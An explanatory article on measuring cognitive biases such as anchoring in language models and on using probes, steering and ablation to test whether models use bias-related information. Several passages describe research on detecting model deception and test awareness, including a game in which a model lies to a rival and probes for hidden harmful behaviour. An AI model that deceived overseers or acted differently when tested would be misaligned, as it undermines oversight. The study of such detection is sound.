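# Steering language models away from cognitive biases: what causal evidence would be needed

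## Cognitive biases in language models and the means of changing a model's internals

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment. For example, people who see an irrelevant number before they estimate a quantity tend to give estimates closer to that number. This effect, called anchoring, became famous through a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of human writing, and many of them make errors that look similar to human ones.

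Rewording the prompt is often not enough to remove a language model's cognitive biases. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step, to reflect, or to ignore the anchor, and found none of these instructions sufficient. Other researchers have instead altered the numbers that a model computes internally while producing an answer. This can make the answers look less biased without changing what caused the bias. Checking whether the cause has changed takes careful measurement and some knowledge of how the models work.

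### Measuring a bias effect

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave small language models a question from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The prompt has three sentences: a statement that a roulette wheel landed on 65, a question about whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is larger or smaller than 65, and a request for a best guess of the percentage.

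The wheel has nothing to do with the United Nations. The wheel and the comparison with its number form the *bias trigger*, the part of a prompt that should not affect the answer but does. The *control prompt* contains only the last question. The *bias effect* is the difference between a model's answers to the prompt with the trigger and to the control prompt.

A single answer is not enough to show a bias. If a model answers 60 after the wheel lands on 65, the number may have raised its answer, or the model may be wrong about the United Nations and would have answered 60 anyway. Telling these apart requires a control prompt that asks the same question without the wheel. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a model every test item twice, once with a trigger and once without, and scores the difference.

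Answers also vary from one run to the next, so a fair comparison needs averages. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sampled each prompt ten times and computed

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_T is the average option chosen with the trigger, μ_C the average without it, and n the number of options on the answer scale. The factor k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means movement in the direction typical of humans. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the trigger made no difference on average. Kraishan is explicit that it measures susceptibility to the trigger and not the quality of either answer.

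A second common measure of anchoring compares a high anchor with a low one. Valencia-Clavijo used anchors of 65 and 10, recorded the probability that a model gives to every answer from 0 to 100 percent, and subtracted the probability-weighted average under the low anchor from that under the high one. Dividing such a difference by the distance between the anchors gives an anchoring index. If a model answers 30 after the wheel shows 10, and 41 after it shows 65, the index is 11/55, or 0.2. An index of 1 means that the answers move as far as the anchors do. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) puts humans at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The index is useful for comparing models, but it leaves out the control prompt, so it cannot show what a model would have answered without an anchor.

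Researchers must also justify treating a trigger as irrelevant. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, showed models the same numbers under two descriptions, as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as a figure from a reliable reference source. A model that follows the random number is biased, but following the reference source may be sensible, even though the figure in this experiment was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

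### What "less biased" has to mean

Take some invented figures for the African question. Let the true percentage be 40. A model answers 42 to the control prompt and 60 after the wheel lands on 65, a bias effect of 18. Two interventions then change the model's internals, with these results:

| | Control answer | Anchored answer | Bias effect | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
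| No intervention | 42 | 60 | 18 | 11 |
| Intervention A | 42 | 44 | 2 | 3 |
| Intervention B | 75 | 75 | 0 | 35 |

Any sensible user would choose intervention A, which leaves a small bias effect but keeps the control answer where it was and brings the anchored answer close to the truth. Intervention B scores better on the bias effect alone because it removes the wheel's influence completely, but it does so by making the model answer 75 whatever the prompt. Both answers are then further from the truth than the anchored answer was before the intervention.

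Something like B appears in real data. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) had models count the errors in a text, with a suggested count in some of the prompts. The counts from GPT-5.4 and two Claude models closely followed the suggestion. Two Gemini models were the least anchored in the test, and their counts hardly changed but were still too low.

Accuracy alone can also mislead, because an anchor sometimes happens to match the correct answer. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) asked four models about the measured effects of 40 public policies and, in one condition, added an invented "analyst consensus" that the policy had done nothing. In 13 of the 21 counter-intuitive cases, the question was yes-or-no and the correct answer was "no", as the false consensus suggested. This made the consensus seem less harmful on counter-intuitive cases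 than on others. Where the policy had raised or lowered something and the model had to pick the direction, accuracy fell from 70% with a plain question to 41.6% with the consensus.

A claim to have reduced a bias needs evidence that the difference between triggered and control answers has shrunk and that answers are at least as accurate as before. Reporting the control answer separately helps, because a jump in that answer, such as from 42 to 75, is the quickest sign that an intervention has done something other than remove the trigger's influence.

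### Which biases the models of 2026 still show

Many textbook biases have nearly vanished from the strongest systems. In the autumn of 2026, Jhang tested six configurations, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One set of problems gave a test's accuracy and the rarity of what it detects, and asked how likely a positive result was to be correct. People tend to neglect the rarity, but all six configurations came within 0.03 of a percentage point of the correct probability on average. Labelling an option as the status quo, or preselecting it, moved the judgments of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by less than 1.5 points.

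Newer models also do far better than GPT-3 on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) reports that Jev, a model that picks from listed options without writing out any reasoning, answered 99% of 150 such questions correctly. Earlier published scores on open-ended versions were 5% for GPT-3 and 96% for ChatGPT-4. Jev also got 96% right on control versions in which the tempting answer is correct, so it is not just avoiding tempting answers.

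Good results on famous problems may owe something to their fame, though. Two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone, yet people often judge otherwise when the pair makes a better story. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev a classic problem of this type and got the right answer in 500 of 500 responses. An adapted version drew the wrong answer in 500 of 500. Across 30 such tasks Jev broke the rule 54% of the time. Jhang wrote new items of the same type, and on these the leading general models held up while two open models did not:

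| Model | Index, random anchor | Index, "reliable source" anchor | Excess probability given to the joint event (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 13.0 |

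In the anchoring columns, the figure of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.20 to 2.24. The near-zero figures for the strong models are more solid, but the questions were factual, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini could often answer them correctly without an anchor.

Anchoring is much easier to find where the model has to estimate. Kraishan tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on managerial scenarios and found a pull toward the anchor in all of them, with an average score of +0.163. In the error-counting test, the sensitivity index reached 1.93 for GPT-5.4 and 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Imperatrice and colleagues put the sum of two dice before a shoplifting case, and Jev's average sentence was 0.47 months longer with a sum of 12 than with a sum of 2. Confidence probably explains part of the spread. *Localizing Anchoring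 Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier behavioural work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and gave way when they were unsure, regardless of whether their answers were accurate.

Some effects now run opposite to the human pattern. People tend to take the sure option when a choice mentions gains and to gamble when it mentions losses. Kraishan measured a framing score of −0.336, which means the wording moved the models considerably, but in the opposite direction. Such a model is still sensitive to irrelevant wording, but it would pass a test that checks only for the human direction. More reasoning did not reliably shrink the scores. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, found that with more reasoning, six models in simulated online shopping became less susceptible to preselected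 products but more susceptible to cues about what other shoppers do.

Whether researchers find a bias also depends on which output they measure. All 2,000 of Jev's responses to sunk-cost problems were against putting more money into a poor project, but mentioning money already spent raised the probability that Jev gave to investing by 5 to 9 points. Imperatrice and colleagues would have found no bias effect if they had only counted choices.

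The largest recent effects come from agents, models that search and act over many steps. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional worlds and swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Putting the one supporting the wrong answer first clearly raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of ten models, by between 7.6 and 66 points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt supplied the full text of all the evidence, the order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten. That comparison changes more than the order, since an agent with the full text has nothing left to look up, but it suggests that single-question tests understate the problem.

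The same experiments include a good example of a control prompt. Xiao and Yu tested whether a record of failed work keeps an agent on a dead-end path by comparing it with an equally long record of neutral work, so that length alone could not explain the result. The failed record lowered the rate of switching to a better strategy by 15 points in Opus 5 and by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, and had no effect in MiniMax M2.5. A wrong hypothesis from the user lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but did not measurably lower Opus 5's.

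Little of the work on models' internals concerns these systems. Changing a model's internal numbers requires access to them, and the companies with the strongest models generally sell only the output. Most intervention studies therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download, that have 4 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* examines Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* traces anchoring inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Huang and colleagues steer Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. An intervention that works in such a model may be unnecessary in a stronger one that doesn't show the bias on simple questions, and it might not help a search agent.

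### The parts of a model and the tools for changing them

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers* (80 in Llama-3.3-70B). Each layer moves information between token positions and transforms it at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers a model computes while processing a text are its *activations*.

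The *residual stream* is the vector at each word position that every layer reads from and adds to. If a layer receives the vector h, it passes on h plus whatever it computed. Information that an early layer adds, such as the wheel landing on 65, can therefore remain available to all later layers. This makes the residual stream a natural place to look for a bias and to intervene.

A *direction* is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent some property. Researchers commonly compute one by averaging the activations for many triggered prompts, doing the same for many control prompts, and subtracting one average from the other. The result captures everything that differs between the groups. For the African question, that includes any shift in the estimate, the mention of roulette, and the triggered prompts' greater length.

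A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train a probe on some prompts and test it on others. Information that a probe can predict is *decodable*. The probe only reads a copy of the activations, so it does not change the model's answer.

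*Steering* adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. The next layer receives h + αv instead of h, where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the *steering strength*. A negative α reverses the vector's direction. To steer against anchoring, one might take the direction that separates anchored from control prompts and subtract a multiple of it at every word position. This subtracts the same amount whether or not the prompt contains an anchor.

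A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Each component, called a *feature*, has its own direction and a number that measures how active it is on a given word. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "numerical comparison". The label is an interpretation of those texts and may miss what the feature does in others.

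*Ablation* removes a feature, a direction or a component of the network, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average. To ablate a direction d of length 1 from an activation h, one subtracts the projection of h onto d, which gives h − (h·d)d. The amount subtracted therefore depends on the activation, whereas steering with a fixed vector adds the same amount every time.

### Three claims to keep apart

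With these tools researchers can argue for three quite different things.

*The bias can be read from the activations.* In the example, a probe on the residual stream might detect whether the wheel came before the question. This would be unsurprising, since the two prompts contain different words. A probe that predicted how far the answer will move would be more informative.

*The model uses the decoded information.* This claim means that changing the information inside the model would change the answer through the model's normal computation. Information can be decodable without being used. For example, one could probably also decode from the same activations that the prompt mentions a roulette wheel rather than a dartboard, but the model's estimate need not depend on that.

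*Changing it reduces the bias.* Here the anchored answer has to move from 60 toward 42, while the control answer stays near 42 and accuracy does not fall. An intervention can do this without acting on the information that the model uses. For example, pushing the model toward lower numbers whenever a prompt contains a comparison would bring 60 down to 44 but would not change how the anchor influences the answer. With the wheel on 10, the same push would make the error worse. Conversely, removing information that the model does use may not help, because the same direction may also carry something the model needs to answer the question.

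## Showing that information about a bias is present

Probes often reach accuracies close to 100%, but these figures are easy to overinterpret because a probe will use any difference between two groups of prompts, including unintended ones.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers start with two groups of prompts, such as anchored and control versions of many estimation questions. They run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at one layer and one position, usually the last token. Each anchored prompt gets the label 1 and each control prompt the label 0. A logistic probe then computes

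p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the recorded activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for a prompt with label 1 and −log(1 − p) for a prompt with label 0. The probe answers "anchored" when w·h + b is positive, so w is a direction in activation space, and researchers sometimes reuse it for steering.

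A probe's accuracy on its training prompts is very little evidence, because activation vectors are so long. Each vector in Qwen3-14B has 5,120 numbers, and a linear probe can almost always fit 750 such vectors perfectly, even if the labels are random. The test has to use held-out prompts, and both versions of a question should go in the same set, either training or test. Huang and colleagues trained on 80% of their prompt pairs and tested on the rest, at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

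High held-out accuracy shows that the two groups' activations differ in a way that a linear rule can detect, and that this difference recurs in new prompts built the same way. It does not identify the difference or show that the model uses the information. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, since the information may be there in a form that a linear rule misses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, therefore recommends probes mainly for generating hypotheses, though it also accepts them as detectors. In one case it describes, a simple linear detector scored above 99% at recognising when a model's hidden harmful behaviour was active. Such a detector can be useful even if it does not track the cause of the behaviour.

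### What a control task checks

An older worry is that the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading out information already in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a check, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have encoded these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag.

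A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy on real parts of speech is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes them. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

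*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control. More recent controls target a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could predict well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position.

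The scores there are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

However, random labels do not protect against a flaw in the prompts. Suppose every control prompt contains an extra sentence. The random labels are unrelated to that sentence, so the probe fails to predict them and its selectivity is high, even if it detects only the extra sentence. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates genuine encoding of the target property, which is too strong for a case like this.

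### Probes that detected an instruction

Huang and colleagues' first probes had this problem. Their benchmark covers four families of bias: judgment (such as anchoring and sunk costs), information processing (such as favouring whichever item comes first), social stereotypes, and response habits (such as picking the first option in a survey). In one judgment example, a supply chain manager has to estimate how likely a project is to fail after hearing about another company's setback. The "neutral" version keeps the same story, including the setback, but starts with an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts.

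The probes distinguished the two versions with over 99% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the result was not due to chance. But they concluded that the probes had detected the instruction rather than the bias. Accuracy was above 99% even at the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the text's meaning. It was also 100% at layer 40 for all 30 kinds of judgment bias, although these have little in common.

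The paper's third reason was that probes trained on one model performed at chance on the other, with an average accuracy of 49.7%. This is weaker evidence because we have no reason to expect separately trained models to store the same information in the same coordinates. Probe weights learned on Llama may be meaningless in Qwen even if both models represent a bias in equivalent ways.

For the second design, Huang and colleagues put "reasoning guidance" in both versions. In the judgment family, the guidance in one version is that earlier examples are often reliable indicators and that such heuristics usually give reasonable answers. In the other, it is that earlier examples do not reliably predict the future and that the heuristics can lead to systematic errors. The guidance has the same number of tokens in both versions, and the scenario and question are identical.

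| Bias family | Mean probe accuracy, first design (Llama / Qwen) | Mean probe accuracy, second design (Llama / Qwen) | Behavioural effect of the first design's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 99.99% / 99.97% | 99.82% / 99.82% | Accuracy −4.4 points |
| Information processing | 99.40% / 99.75% | 98.43% / 97.91% | Accuracy −1.1 points |
| Social | 99.73% / 99.56% | 93.83% / 93.91% | Accuracy +5.9 points |
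| Response | 99.91% / 99.94% | 99.59% / 98.80% | Position independence +40.5 points |

The last column, an average over three models, shows that decodability is a poor guide to behaviour. The debiasing instruction was almost perfectly decodable in every family, but it made judgment answers slightly worse while greatly reducing the preference for the first option in surveys.

### What the redesigned probes may have learned

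According to Huang and colleagues, the second set of results shows that models encode "bias-related reasoning policies". Matching the two blocks of guidance rules out two trivial explanations, the presence of an instruction and its length. It does not rule out a third, that the probes are detecting the advice itself.

The labels record which advice a prompt contains. The models gave no answers in this experiment, so the labels do not depend on whether an answer would have been biased. The trigger cannot explain the result, since both versions contain the same scenario.

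The advice also came from fixed templates. In the judgment family, only one of the two texts contains the phrase "systematic errors", so a word search would separate the prompts perfectly without a language model. Holding out 20% of the pairs does not fix this, because the held-out prompts have new scenarios but the same advice.

The advice in the information-processing family is about vivid events being easy to recall, which has little to do with the benchmark's tasks of choosing the better of two AI-written responses. The probes were still about 98% accurate.

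The redesign also shows some of the warning signs that led Huang and colleagues to reject their first version. If the means in the table cover all 80 layers, as the layout of the results suggests, the judgment probes were accurate at almost every layer. Even if a single layer accounted for all the errors, its accuracy would be 85.6%. Llama's probe for social bias did best at layer 2. Huang and colleagues do report significantly better accuracy in middle and late layers than in early ones, which counts somewhat in the redesign's favour.

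They also compare the probe directions of different layers, since a direction that stays similar throughout the network suggests a surface pattern. They say that similarity between distant layers dropped in the new design, but they give averages of 0.18 and 0.14 for the old design and "below 0.3" for the new one, which does not establish a drop.

Advice to trust a heuristic may put the model into a biased way of reasoning, but a model can also represent advice without following it. Steering along these directions did lower the measured bias, although random directions lowered it too. To show that the probe detects the biased reasoning and not just the advice, its score would have to predict which answers are biased among prompts with the same advice. Huang and colleagues did track the scores while the models wrote their answers, but again compared the two kinds of advice. For response biases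 in Llama, the separation between the two disappeared during writing, with an AUROC of 0.522.

### When two labels always agree

The same difficulty arises in a study of reasoning. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 deductive, inductive and abductive problems to Qwen3-14B. The deductive problems came from a logic test, the inductive ones from a set of science questions, and the abductive ones from a third dataset, in which the model must find the best explanation of two observations. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

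The probe could just as well have been identifying the dataset as the type of reasoning. All the deductive problems came from one dataset, all the inductive problems from another and all the abductive problems from a third, so both sets of labels divided the problems in the same way. A probe for the dataset also scored 100%.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They fitted a regression that predicts the activations from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and kept only what the regression could not predict. Probes on what was left scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that all of the separation had come from format.

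The conclusion does not follow, because this procedure would have given the same result whatever the activations encoded. Consider the dataset labels alone. For a problem i from dataset k, the regression predicts the average activation of that dataset, μ_k, and leaves the remainder

r_i = h_i − μ_k

These remainders average to zero within each dataset, and therefore within each kind of reasoning, since datasets and kinds of reasoning coincide. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from activations, proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average. With three equally large classes, a constant guess is right a third of the time. Adding the other two variables does not change this. The result is only approximate because the form of regression that Sahoo and colleagues used shrinks its estimates slightly.

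They acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a version that omits the dataset labels for future work. In another check, however, the probe remained nearly perfect when they kept only the datasets with four answer options. The number of options therefore cannot explain the separation, though vocabulary and subject still could.

In one of two further tests that did not rely on the probe's accuracy, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5% of cases. If the descriptions capture the differences between the kinds at all, this suggests that the model reasons in much the same way for all three.

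They also steered the model along the difference between its average activations for two kinds of reasoning, using at most 15 problems it had previously got wrong. The model solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when steered along 20 random directions of equal length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The test therefore did not show that the targeted direction was better than a random one, but it could easily have missed a real effect, since on 15 problems the difference is six solved against about five. The study shows that 100% accuracy was no evidence for separate kinds of reasoning, but it does not show that the probe detected format.

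Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between labels *perfect aliasing* and shows how badly it can mislead. In one game, a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to detect the true bit using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006, meaning it almost always scored cases where the bit was 0 above cases where it was 1.

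The true bit was clearly present in conversations with rivals, although the first probe seemed to show that it was gone. That probe was trained on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so training could not determine which of the two it would track. With rivals, they are opposites. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe also had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may only have read a stored copy of it.

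### The direction depends on the wording

Huang and colleagues used one pair of guidance texts per family. Work on other properties suggests that a different pair could have given a quite different direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to capture whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He paired each of six test announcements with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, and used the same tasks with all 36 pairs.

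Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, or about 68 degrees apart. Depending on the wording, larger Qwen2.5 models seemed either more or less aware of being tested than smaller ones. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, even under generous assumptions. That estimate is for test awareness and may not apply to biases.

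A classifier that only counted words could also tell apart the standard test items for this property, with an AUROC of 0.993. Running such a classifier on the prompts of a bias study would take minutes and show how much more accurate the probe is than word counts alone.

Deception probes are similarly sensitive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 of them in Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the training facts, the tokens used and the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, which Huang and colleagues also probed, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

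Retraining the probe for each wording can exaggerate the differences. For one version of the secret-bit game, Jayabahu's retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over unchanged from another wording scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both had scored perfectly on allies. A bias study should therefore train the probe on several wordings, test it on one left out of training, and report how a probe performs without retraining.

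### Prompts that would separate the explanations

A "bias probe" might detect the trigger, an instruction about the bias, the format of the task, or the biased answer that the model is about to give. Only the last of these would be a forecast of biased behaviour. For the question about African countries in the United Nations, the following comparisons would help to tell them apart:

| What the probe might detect | Prompts to compare | What to keep the same |
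|---|---|---|
| The trigger | The wheel lands on 65 and the question mentions 65; the wheel lands on red and the question mentions no number | Length, topic, advice, format |
| The instruction | Advice to trust a first impression; advice to doubt it | Anchor, question, format |
| The format | A free estimate; a choice between lettered options in random order | Anchor, question, advice |
| The coming biased answer | Anchored prompts after which the answer moves a lot; anchored prompts after which it hardly moves | Presence of an anchor, advice, format |

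These variations are best combined in one experiment, so that anchors appear with both kinds of advice and in both formats. Researchers can then test the probe where the explanations predict different scores, for instance on anchored prompts that the model answers without bias. A probe that still gives these prompts a high score is detecting the trigger. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies this strategy to lie detectors, testing them on statements where the truth tends to be the less likely answer, to conflict with the beliefs of a role the model is playing, or to go against the model's instructions.

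Jhang's anchoring prompts already provide part of such a design. They keep the number in the prompt but change its relevance by describing it as either random or from a "reliable source". A probe that scores both descriptions the same is probably detecting the number, not whether the model has a good reason to follow it.

A probe that predicts whether the model's coming answer will be biased must be trained on both high and low anchors. If all the anchors are high, biased answers are also unusually large, and the probe may only learn to predict large numbers. With low anchors, biased answers are unusually small, so predicting large numbers would not identify them.

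The probe's label should be the average distance that the anchor moves the answers to a prompt, measured against the control prompt. The probe cannot predict a single answer, because the activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time the model reads it, even if the sampled answers differ.

Uncertainty is another confound. Earlier behavioural work found that anchors shift models' answers mainly when the models are uncertain, so a probe could predict biased answers just by detecting hard questions. Researchers can measure how much the model's answers to each control prompt vary and test how well this variation alone predicts the anchor's effect. If the probe predicts the effect no better, it may be detecting only uncertainty.

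## Showing that the model uses the information

A probe that correctly predicts how far an anchor will move a model's answer may be detecting a by-product of the bias. A speedometer needle shows a car's speed, but turning the needle by hand does not slow the car. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

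### Use, necessity and sufficiency

The prompt has to stay the same in such a test, because rewording it changes many activations at once. If a researcher replaces the 65 in the African question with 10 and the answer drops, the anchor matters, but any of thousands of activations could have carried its influence. The change to the activations also has to affect the answer through the model's normal computation, as the definition of use requires. A large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's answer, often by making the output incoherent, and such a change doesn't meet this requirement.

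Information is *necessary* for a bias if removing it makes the bias go away. To test this on the African question, researchers would erase the anchor from the activations of the anchored run and see whether the answer falls from 60 toward 42. Information is *sufficient* if inserting it produces the bias. To test this, they would copy the anchor's representation into the control run and see whether the answer rises from 42 toward 60.

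Information can be sufficient without being necessary. A model that stores the anchor in two places may still answer 60 after one copy is erased, even if inserting either copy into the control run would raise the answer. Information can also be necessary without being sufficient. The model needs the information that the question asks for a percentage, and erasing it would ruin the anchored answer. Inserting it into the control run would change nothing, because that run already contains it.

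Small networks trained on brackets are a clean example because the task is fully known. In the string ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer networks on such strings in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. A probe could predict the nesting depth from the residual stream fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. Yet ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

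The networks relied on attention, the mechanism that moves information between word positions. At each closing bracket, the second layer attended almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4, so the link was necessary. To test sufficiency, Sharma and colleagues copied activations from an intact run into a corrupted one. Copies taken after the second layer's attention step restored every answer, while copies taken before it restored none.

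The result for depth applies only to the place where they removed it. Further interventions on the inputs to attention suggested that the decodable directions help determine where the second layer attends.

### A perfect probe on an idle unit

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network in which one can check the difference between decodable and used by hand. It takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. In between it computes three numbers:

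u₁ = i + j  u₂ = i + j + k  u₃ = k

output = 0·u₁ + 1·u₂ + 0·u₃

A probe on u₁ recovers i + j exactly, but the output gives u₁ a weight of zero. On the input (1, 2, 3), the three units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the first unit is 9. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace its first unit with 9, the output is 0·9 + 1·6 + 0·3, which is still 6.

Suppose a second network computes the same three units but has output weights of 1, 0 and 1. It adds i + j to k, so it also gives the right sum for every input. Because the two networks have the same answers and internal numbers, no probe on the units could distinguish them. The replacement does distinguish them, because the second network's output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

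The first network does depend on i + j, but through u₂. Anyone who claims that a network uses information therefore has to specify where in the network it is used. Similarly, an anchor could influence a language model's answer through one set of activations while a probe reads an unused copy of the anchor in another.

### Erasing a property from a language model

Language models have no units with known meanings, so researchers first have to find the information they want to remove. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Their procedure has five steps:

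1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations.
2. Project the activations so that the directions used by the classifier are gone.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until a classifier does at most one point better than always naming the most common class.
4. Give the erased activations to the rest of the model and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
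5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

If the model uses the property at that point, step 4 should reduce its accuracy more than step 5 does. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
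| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that was decodable but not used. The probes identified them far more often than chance, yet removing this information did not worsen BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used it in earlier layers.

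They also report a rank correlation near zero between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure (p = 0.871). With only six properties, a correlation would have to be about 0.9 to be significant, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation.

The result also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions.

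### Why the random erasures are needed

BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Erasing syntactic relations meant removing 738 directions, and a model left with only 30 will fail at almost any task. Removing random directions instead lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the fall to 7.1% under targeted removal would have happened whatever the directions represented. The comparison is much more informative for coarse parts of speech, where random removal lowered accuracy by about 4 points and targeted removal by 32.

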